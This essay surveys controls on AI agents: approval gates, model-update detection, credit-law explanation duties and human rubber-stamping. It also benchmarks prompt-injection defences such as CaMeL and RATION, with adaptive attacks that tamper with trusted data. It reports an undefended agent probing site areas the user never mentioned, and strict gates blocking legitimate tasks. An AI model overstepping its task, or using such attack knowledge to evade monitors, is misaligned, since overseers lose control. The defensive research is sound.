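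A model can give different verdicts on identical inputs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models judge the same material repeatedly at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped 2.8% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini's 7.9%, probably because of the rounding and batching effects that Thinking Machines Lab identified. These are older models, and they weren't judging agents' actions.

An agent can also reach the same decision through different steps. In one of Khatchadourian's setups, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. All three runs reached the same decision on 84% of the problems, but they made the same sequence of tool calls on only 26%. On one problem, all three runs decided to quarantine a faulty record, but only one also tried to alert a person.

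Such figures depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, the chance that k independent runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs but only 43% for eight. A vendor can therefore make a gate look more consistent by testing it fewer times.

Engineers can avoid this variation by storing the model's replies. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that reuses the stored reply to an identical request instead of calling the model again. This shows whether the rest of the gate handled the reply correctly, for instance whether it blocked a payment after the model returned "deny", but not whether the model would return "deny" again. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, does not guarantee exact replay of a hosted model, on the grounds that running the same prompt a month later is a new experiment.

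### When the vendor changes the model

The company may no longer have access to the model that made the decision. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied what nine AI providers disclose about changes to their models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a way to request a fixed snapshot. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the model described in the safety evaluation.

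A model name in a log may refer to several models. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. A provider can also change hidden instructions, safety filters or how it routes requests without changing the model's weights. If an auditor replays a decision and gets a different verdict, they can't easily tell whether an update or ordinary variation caused the difference. TRACE logs both the model name the software requested and the one the provider reports, but this catches only changes that the provider reports.

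Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect unreported changes. They repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" and record the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. For each token, they average the values from two periods, a₁ and a₂, and then calculate

S = the average of |a₁ − a₂| over all the tokens

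The method tests whether S is larger than chance would explain by shuffling the samples between the two periods many times and recalculating S each time. In tests on small models, it detected a single step of additional training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models this way for more than four months. The 14 hosted by Fireworks changed nine times in total, or about 2.2 times per model per year. Some of these changes may have come from new hardware or software rather than new weights, and the test doesn't show whether any verdicts changed. It also requires token probabilities, which were available for 23% of the models they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter. A company that must be able to replay its gate's decisions can run an open-weight model itself, though it may have to accept a less capable one.

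### Is the stated reason the real one?

A language model can write a reason for its verdict, which most fraud models can't. But it produces that reason the same way it produces any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches what led to the verdict.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested this at the bank BNY. They gave eight models 100 artificial prompts, each combining an ordinary request with three or four risky elements, such as personal data or a request for illegal advice. The models rated each prompt's risk from 1 to 5 and named the three factors that had influenced the rating most. The researchers then removed one element at a time and ran each altered prompt three times:

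necessity = runs in which removing the element changes the rating / all runs

They also measured sufficiency, which is how often the rating stays the same when that element is the only risky one left. The two measures can differ. If a prompt contains two elements that would each justify a rating of 5, removing either one doesn't change the rating, so neither looks necessary although both are sufficient.

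In 25.8% of the responses, the model left out an element that was more necessary than one it named. By the sufficiency measure, the figure was 8.9%. Each prompt had only three or four elements, so the models had few chances to leave out an important one. In a second task, matching clients to financial advisers using 18 facts, both figures were close to 58%. When rating risk, the models named attempts to bypass safety rules most often, but harmful requests had more effect on their ratings, so an auditor who counted the stated reasons would have misjudged what drove the scores. More reasoning helped on the sufficiency measure, where GPT-5.4's omissions fell from 25% without reasoning to 3% at the highest setting.

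Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that irrelevant information can substantially change a model's explanation even when its verdict stays the same. They asked five small models to compare pairs of summaries, and varied only the labels attributing each summary to a type of system. The paper also describes 2025 research in which more advanced reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

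The models then had to quote their evidence and lock it before choosing a summary. When they learned that the labels had been false, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% without this step. The experiment involved summaries, not security decisions, but a gate could also write down its evidence before its verdict.

In the March design of Claude Code's classifier, most approvals come from the first stage, which doesn't state its reasons, so an auditor who finds a mistaken approval there has no explanation to test.

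With a numeric score, engineers can directly test whether an input changed the decision. If removing the matching purchase order raises the $1,800 invoice's score from 2% to 9%, above the 5% threshold, the order was decisive. They can do the same with a language model if they repeat each test enough times to allow for random variation, but the result describes the original decision only if they still have the model that made it.

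### Rules can be hard to explain too

When a rule blocks an action, the logged reason can be true but no help to the person who requested the action. Suppose an agent tries to pay a new supplier $18,000 under the two Cedar rules described earlier. The gate blocks the payment and logs that the supplier isn't on the approved list. The company adds the supplier, and the gate blocks the payment again because the amount exceeds $10,000.

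Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, shows exactly when this happens. Let each R be a smallest set of facts that is enough by itself to cause the refusal, and let C be the facts that the explanation names. Changing only those facts can reverse the refusal if and only if

C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every R

The explanation therefore has to name at least one fact from every independent cause. Arunkumar tested seven rule sets from access-control software and US benefit programmes. In six, naming a single cause was almost never enough when a refusal had more than one.

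Arunkumar also had 20 language models explain the refusals. Of the explanations that fully described at least one true cause, 37% would have left the person with another refusal. The strongest models did much better, but most still struggled when a refusal had four or more causes.

These policies were small. The one for federal student aid used only ten facts, yet 3,246 of its 3,428 possible refusals had more than one cause. Nobody could work out the combined effect of thousands of such rules by reading them. Arunkumar's software found every cause by trying every combination of facts, which quickly becomes impractical as policies grow. A solver doesn't have to try each combination, so people can audit a policy that is too large to read if it is written in a language designed for such analysis.

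Arunkumar warns that listing every reason for an access refusal can help an attacker probe the policy. A company could keep the full list in its log and give the agent less detail, but the agent may then find it harder to choose a permitted alternative.

### Error rates instead of proof

Rewording a language-model gate's instructions can change what it refuses, even if the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms. A Claude Haiku model judged this unsafe under a policy that said "must not", but safe when the policy said "is prohibited from". This one case doesn't show how often such reversals happen. For a Cedar policy, a solver could have proved that the equivalent edit changed nothing.

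Auditors can instead measure how often a learned gate errs, as the EU does when it lets payment providers skip authentication only while their fraud rates stay low. They can also test each update on a fixed set of requests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring

D = the probability that the old and new versions treat a request differently

Suppose a company runs 1,000 saved requests through both versions and 40 outcomes change. If 30 outcomes also differ between two runs of the old version, most of the 40 changes are probably random. The company should still inspect them, since a few could be new misses.

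For a regulator or an insurer, a measured error rate may be more useful than a readable policy, because a policy can be clear and still let fraud through. But the company can't use an error rate to explain to an honest supplier why it hasn't paid. Credit law has dealt with this problem for decades, because lenders also use scores to refuse individual applicants.

### What the law requires of credit scores

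In the United States, Regulation B entitles rejected credit applicants to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't merely say that the applicant's score was too low. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to be factors that the lender scored. One method it suggests for choosing them is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed. If those applicants averaged 40 points for payment history and 30 for income, and the rejected applicant got 10 and 25, payment history is the main reason.

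In the EU, the leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken data protection law by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

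The EU court ruled in February 2025 that such a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

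By this standard, publishing a scoring formula or a thousand rules would not count as an explanation. The text a model generates to explain its verdict might not either, since the company has to describe what it actually did. A company that can't reproduce its decisions will struggle to say how different data would have changed the result, because the most direct way to find out is to rerun the scoring with that data.

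These laws protect people, so an agent has no right to know why a gate blocked its payment. But if an agent refuses someone a loan, that person has the same rights as if a conventional scoring system had made the decision.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) will require systems that the act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 will require the systems' designers to make effective human oversight possible, including by letting a person override or stop the system.

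Whether these duties apply to an agent depends mainly on its purpose. The law firm Cooley lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would probably fall under the act's high-risk rules, while one that pays invoices or edits code for a company usually would not.

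None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the areas Cooley lists. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Cooley gives a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

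Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems. It doesn't mention thresholds, prompts or model versions, so a company might comply and still be unable to replay a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are also inadequate when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. If the invoice company's clerk approves a payment with "2%" shown beside it, an ordinary log records the approval but not whether the clerk looked at the invoice.

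## Does an advisory score stay advisory?

A clerk who sees a risk score beside an invoice formally makes the final decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit code, draws on older automation research to distinguish two ways advice fails. People can rely on it too much, or they can stop using it, often because of false alarms. If the clerk pays every invoice scored at 2%, the advisory score has become a granting gate with a short delay. The company gains no protection from a score the clerk never looks at, but still pays to run the model.

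### Approving nearly everything

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

People can approve almost every request and still read each one. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of whether they read them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had run Claude Code with its permission checks switched off or told it to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

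Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt often interrupts other work to show a single command. Part of the gap is unrelated to attention, because users also reject plans that are safe but not what they want.

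### One planted command

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

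Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the breakdown follows from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If a person who behaved like these testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People might read more carefully if they saw only a few doubtful requests, but the experiment didn't test that.

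The sample is large enough that chance matters little, with a 95% interval for the testers' rate of about 12% to 16%. The design is a bigger concern. The testers worked in a test environment, so a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs, and some may have reasonably assumed nothing there was worth protecting. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more eager to keep the work moving. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either side in this experiment, which matters because a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

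Testers seemed to become less vigilant as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose each command's position at random.

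The company that ran the study also sells the classifier. Willison, who is sceptical of Anthropic's broader security claims, accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. The 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how often developers would notice a threat to their own database, but the study's flaws would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

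The setting probably matters too. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, perhaps because the session was short and each prompt described the consequence in plain words. Their answers also varied with the stakes, as 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

People who saw only the actions a model had referred to them blocked no more of the excessive ones than people who saw more prompts. Someone who reviews only the requests a model flags may therefore still approve many of them.

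### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, without close review. Most (64%) often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

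Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could easily be chance. This habit was more common among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

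Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without reading them.

Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, so the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The answers describe what people believe they do. The associations don't establish causation; for example, hearing about an incident probably doesn't make anyone careless.

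Users can approve harmful actions through carelessness or because the prompt doesn't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on files. (Some reports involved both.) For example, if a prompt asks to run `python3 setup.py`, even a careful user can't tell from it what the script will do.

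For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue. A gate that learned from such approvals would send even fewer actions to a person for review.

### When the advice is reassuring

The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw a command without any assessment of it. A low score might make people even less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of one's own judgment. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A clerk who pays a fake invoice scored at 2% might be making either error, depending on whether they read the 2% as a recommendation to pay or only as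 the absence of a warning.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two well-known examples of automated advice influencing people's judgment. In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, people in a flight simulation followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In 2020, other researchers found that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

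The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when they already had a favourable view of AI, or when the correction took extra work. The clerk faces the same incentive, since paying an invoice takes one click and questioning it may take a phone call.

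Following a score can still be better than ignoring it. Suppose 20 fraudulent invoices arrive in a year. The score flags 15 of them, and a clerk working alone would catch 60%, or 12. A clerk who follows the score blindly catches 15. A clerk who refuses everything the score flags and checks the rest as carefully as before would catch three of the remaining five, for a total of 18. But if low scores make the clerk so trusting that they catch only 5% of the fraud the score misses, the total falls back to about 15, which the company could get from the score without paying a clerk.

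One remedy is to make the clerk decide before the score appears. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. Deciding first also takes longer, so a company would have to reserve it for larger payments or a random sample.

### Warnings that changed nothing

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported the following March that Target's new detection software had detected the thieves' malware and raised alerts before most of the data left the network. A monitoring team in India passed the warning to the security staff in Minneapolis, who didn't stop the theft. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's team had reportedly turned that function off.

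Target's staff seem to have read the alerts, since the company said they had evaluated the activity and decided that it didn't need immediate follow-up. Leaving automatic deletion off wasn't strange either, because Target had begun installing the software only about six months earlier, and NIST's guide recommends starting without automatic blocking. The danger is that a cautious setting for a trial period stays in place after people have begun to rely on the system. Automatic deletion would have acted without staff having to be persuaded first, though it might not have ended the attack, because the thieves could have tried again.

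People can value a warning and still do little about it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings about risks in an AI system's answers. Users rated 70% of the warnings about possibly false statements as helpful, and said they checked important or doubtful claims more often. But in most interactions, users continued without explicitly responding to the warning, and scrutiny didn't increase significantly across the group.

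American courts have tried advisory scores on a much larger scale. Judges in Kentucky see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the effects of a 2011 law that required them to consider it. According to The Intercept (2020), judges' decisions changed at first, especially for defendants whom the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the effect had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

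Judges don't always drift away from a score so completely. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied scores for people convicted of felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But they were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as more likely to reoffend. They departed from the score because it didn't measure culpability, and courts have long treated young people as less culpable and therefore deserving of lighter sentences.

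Judges can also use a score to justify a decision they have already reached. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures on their decisions. A judge's agreement with a score therefore doesn't show that the score persuaded the judge.

### When the score is the decision

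European courts have had to decide how much influence an advisory score can have before it counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to list the factors or their weights. It added that the lenders it advised made the actual decisions.

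The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the SCHUFA ruling (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing a score is itself such a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

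The judges worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless a contract requires it, national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

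The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes too heavy. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog notes that the court relied on the German court's description of banks as depending strongly on the score. A lender that often grants loans to people with low scores might therefore fall outside the rule. The European Commission has since proposed weakening this part of the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus*, published by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early draft compromise among EU governments dropped the proposal.

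The ruling wouldn't normally apply to a company's $1,800 invoice, but the court's reasoning suits an agent gate well, because it depends on how often the person in charge departs from what the score suggests, not on the formal arrangement.

### Testing for departures

The invoice company can measure this with a departure rate:

departure rate = decisions that differ from what the score suggests / all decisions made with the score in view

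It should calculate the rate separately for low and high scores. Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive from new suppliers. Of these, 950 score below 5%, which suggests paying, and 50 score higher, which suggests refusing. Three clerks might handle them as follows:

| Clerk | Low-scored invoices refused | High-scored invoices paid | Overall departure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every score | 0 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 0% |
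| Ignores the score | 38 of 950 | 48 of 50 | 8.6% |
| Weighs the score | 10 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 2% |

The clerk who ignores the score departs from it most often, so more departures don't necessarily mean better judgment. That clerk refuses 4% of invoices whatever their score. The clerk who weighs the score usually follows it but makes exceptions in both directions, refusing about 1% of low-scored invoices and 80% of high-scored ones.

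A clerk who never refuses an invoice with a low risk score may be deferring to the score, or may be checking carefully and agreeing with a very good score every time. The company can find out which by hiding the score on a random sample of invoices. If the clerk refuses six of 200 low-scored invoices when the score is hidden and none of 200 when it is visible, seeing the score has probably led the clerk to approve invoices they would otherwise have questioned.

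It can also copy Anthropic's method by planting fake invoices with low scores, after arranging for the bank to stop any payment on them. If the clerk catches none of 50, the true catch rate is probably below about 6%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to failed attacks. This tests whether the clerk can correct the score's most expensive mistakes, which rarely show up in ordinary invoices.

The reasons people give for departing from the score matter as much as how often they do it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of approvals and refusals alone can't distinguish a real review from a rubber stamp. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing with the advice as well as for rejecting it, and auditing a sample of the agreements. A useful reason names something the score didn't take into account, unlike "Looks fine",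 which could appear on every invoice. The clerk might write that they phoned the supplier on a number from the ledger, or that the company never ordered the work.

Written reasons can be excuses, as Esthappan's interviews suggest, so the company should compare them with outcomes. If the scores are well calibrated, ten invoices scored at 2% should include a fraudulent one only about 18% of the time. If the clerk refused ten such invoices and four turn out to be fraudulent, the clerk is noticing something the model misses. If none do, the refusals may be no better than chance, though ten cases are too few to be sure.

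All of this requires a record of the score's recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed log or audit their agents' actions.

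## What does an agent lose if learned judgment is shut out?

A company that distrusts both the score and the clerk who reads it could leave every decision to written rules. Planted text could not persuade such a gate to release a payment, but the agent would fail at some honest work that the rules didn't foresee. Researchers measure this trade-off by running an agent on a fixed set of tasks, with and without planted instructions, and reporting three rates:

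benign utility = tasks completed with no attack / all tasks

utility under attack = attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task / all attacked runs

attack success rate = attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met / all attacked runs

The last two can add up to more than 100%, because an agent may pay both the user's invoice and the attacker's in the same run. A gate that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the other two.

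### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the usual tests overstate how well strict defences work. On AgentDojo, an agent can work out nearly every step from the user's request, and only 6 of the 97 tasks force it to change its plan partway through. A gate can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan.

All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning, and they take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. For example, when an agent tries to transfer more than $500, the simulated bank replies that it has emailed a one-time password. The agent has to open the mailbox, find the code and enter it, and a plan based only on the user's request wouldn't include those steps. The bank's message is also an instruction from outside, so a detector that looks for such instructions may discard it.

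CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading anything from outside, completed none of these tasks with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested. Progent, which can update its rules during a task, completed between 1.7% and 28.3%. Progent's errors in assigning tools accumulated until the agent had lost almost every useful tool. Learned detectors often reduced task completion just as much. With ProtectAI's text classifier, agents completed at most 1.7% of the tasks, because the classifier couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

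### How RATION sets its limits

In October 2026, a team from Perplexity, an AI search company, and Purdue University tested a more flexible kind of rule. *RATION* applies JASON's idea of a limit on accumulated risk by counting what an agent does. (It has no leases, prices or refilling budget, contrary to the earlier account of it.)

Before deployment, a language model sorts past requests into categories, such as payments or scheduling. For each category, software lists the tools that the agent used in past runs. It also records the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the amount of text the model processed. The threshold for each measure is the 95th percentile, so roughly one normal run in 20 exceeds it. If there are fewer than 20 past runs, the threshold is the highest value recorded.

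When a new request arrives, a model picks its category and extracts any limits the user stated. If the user asks the agent to email a report to Alice in at most two messages, the policy permits one recipient and two emails. After that, the gate uses no model. A deterministic monitor blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the list.

The monitor only holds a call that would exceed one of the three thresholds, and each hold raises that threshold by half. After k holds, an original threshold of T has become

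T × 1.5ᵏ

An agent with a threshold of 10 calls would be held six times on the way to 100 calls. The holds make an agent reconsider, but they can't stop one that keeps insisting.

RATION relies on a model's judgment without using a learned risk score. The model writes the policy before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted, and the monitor then compares each count with its own limit. The model can still misread the user's request, but a malicious email can't cause that mistake.

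### Thirteen defences on four benchmarks

The team compared RATION with 13 other defences. Each cell in this selection shows benign utility, then attack success rate. CaMeL and Progent enforce rules, while PI Detector (the ProtectAI classifier) and DataSentinel are learned detectors. DTap covers 14 fields of work, and ASB consists of short tasks.

| Defence | DTap | AgentDyn | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
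| None | 80.7% / 38.7% | 68.3% / 53.7% | 86.0% / 62.5% | 77.8% / 46.8% |
| CaMeL | 68.7% / 28.4% | 0% / 0.2% | 42.5% / 0.2% | 44.8% / 19.0% |
| Progent | 77.1% / 31.1% | 6.7% / 2.2% | 80.9% / 7.1% | 81.0% / 0.7% |
| PI Detector | 56.3% / 26.3% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 50.5% / 9.0% | 80.0% / 37.5% |
| DataSentinel | 45.1% / 21.6% | 15.0% / 20.6% | 52.7% / 19.8% | 80.7% / 39.0% |
| RATION | 80.4% / 16.5% | 63.3% / 1.4% | 83.6% / 0.0% | 80.0% / 0.0% |

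On AgentDyn, the agent completed 41 of the 60 tasks without a defense, 38 with RATION, four with Progent and none with CaMeL. With the two learned detectors, it completed one and nine, and DataSentinel still let about a fifth of the attacks succeed. So replacing strict rules with a learned detector doesn't necessarily restore the agent's ability to complete tasks. The loss also depends heavily on the tasks. On ASB, Progent stopped nearly every attack with no measurable loss in task completion.

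Other comparisons support this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that defences that check an agent's actions often block legitimate instructions that depend on context. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found a similar trade-off in learned checks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Narrow checks raised few false alarms but missed other kinds of attack, while broader checks made the agents much less useful.

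A good defence can also help an agent finish its work, because a hijacked agent often neglects the user's task. On AgentDojo, utility under attack was 58.2% without a defence and 76.9% with RATION. On DTap's telecom tasks, RATION used about a third more tokens than the undefended agent, while Progent used 2.6 times as many.

### Which limits did the work?

The team added RATION's controls one at a time to see what each contributed. These are the results on AgentDyn:

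| Controls in force | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% | 65.0% |
| Plus list of tools from past runs | 5.9% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% | 63.3% |

The limits that users stated in their requests account for about 85% of the fall in attack success. The thresholds from past runs stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent then completed 38 tasks instead of 42, a difference that could easily be chance. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds didn't change the attack success rate.

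A company with a new agent has no past runs to rely on. When the team used invented requests instead, the attack success rate hardly changed, but benign utility fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB.

Counting can also catch an agent that oversteps even when there is no attacker. In one test, an agent was given 12 web tasks that each required a missing page. Undefended, it acted unsafely in 10 of them, mostly by probing parts of the site the user hadn't mentioned. With RATION, it did so in none. Each extra attempt may have looked reasonable by itself, but together they exceeded what similar tasks normally need.

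The team also tested adaptive attacks on the telecom tasks. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time against RATION. An automated attacker with knowledge of RATION's design and up to 200 runs to refine each attack succeeded 15.7% of the time. All the successful adaptive attacks altered information that RATION assumes is trustworthy, and protecting that information reduced the rate to 1.2%, even after the attacker adapted again. The same attacks succeeded more often against most of the other defences. The team tuned the attacks only to RATION, so the other defences might do even worse against attacks tuned to them.

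### How far can the comparison be trusted?

RATION's designers ran the comparison, and some of the rival systems they tested were only approximations. On DTap, they used a version of CaMeL that tracks data less precisely than the original, so its 28.4% attack success rate is weak evidence about the original design. On ASB, they switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration. CaMeL's zero utility on AgentDyn matches what Li and colleagues found, but this adds little confirmation because both teams used the version of CaMeL that comes with the benchmark.

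CaMeL's results on AgentDojo also vary between studies. Li and colleagues say it has near-zero attack success and high utility. RATION's team measured a benign utility of 42.5%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, or 29.9%.

Differences in setup may explain part of this. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two models. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the runs with its policy checks off, but only 37.5% with them on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points to the tool descriptions. CaMeL writes a program to handle a tool's output before receiving any, so it needs the output format in advance. AgentDojo's standard descriptions don't specify the format, and CaMeL's developers had to add it for their own evaluation. A company would have to add the formats only once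 for each set of tools.

CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn is close to a worst case, because every task there needs the one thing CaMeL's design rules out. If a company's work were split evenly between tasks like AgentDojo's and tasks like AgentDyn's, CaMeL would complete about 21% of it and an undefended agent about 77%, by RATION's figures. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. If a company had a clerk available to confirm actions, a blocked task might be delayed rather than lost.

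How much a strict gate prevents also depends on the model. RATION used the older GPT-4.1 on three of the benchmarks because the newer GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack on two of them. Without any defence, the attack success rate with GPT-5.4 was 0.0% on AgentDyn and 0.2% on AgentDojo. For an agent running on such a model, a strict gate would reduce utility on AgentDyn without preventing any attacks that the benchmark measures. But 53.3% of prompt injection attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 on DTap's travel tasks, where an automated attacker had refined them.

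### What companies gain from fewer stops

Benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent finishes, but companies also care how long it can work without someone's attention. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in which users approve requests themselves. In their sample of 10,000 actions, 720 requests would have interrupted the user without Auto-review, but only three did. At 30 seconds per approval, that would save users about six hours.

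The sandbox had already let the other 9,280 actions run without anyone judging them. The sandbox alone cut the number of stops by a factor of 14 compared with asking about every action, and the reviewer cut the remaining stops by a factor of 240.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under its previous default. Anthropic adds that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared codebase). Anthropic doesn't say how many were accepted, or whether it compared auto mode users with other people or with their own earlier work.

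If the comparison was between auto mode users and other people, selection could explain the whole difference. Suppose heavy users submit ten changes a month and light users six, whichever mode they choose. If 75% of auto mode users are heavy users, compared with 30% of everyone else, auto mode users average 9 changes a month and everyone else averages 7.2, a gap of 25% even though auto mode has no effect in this example.

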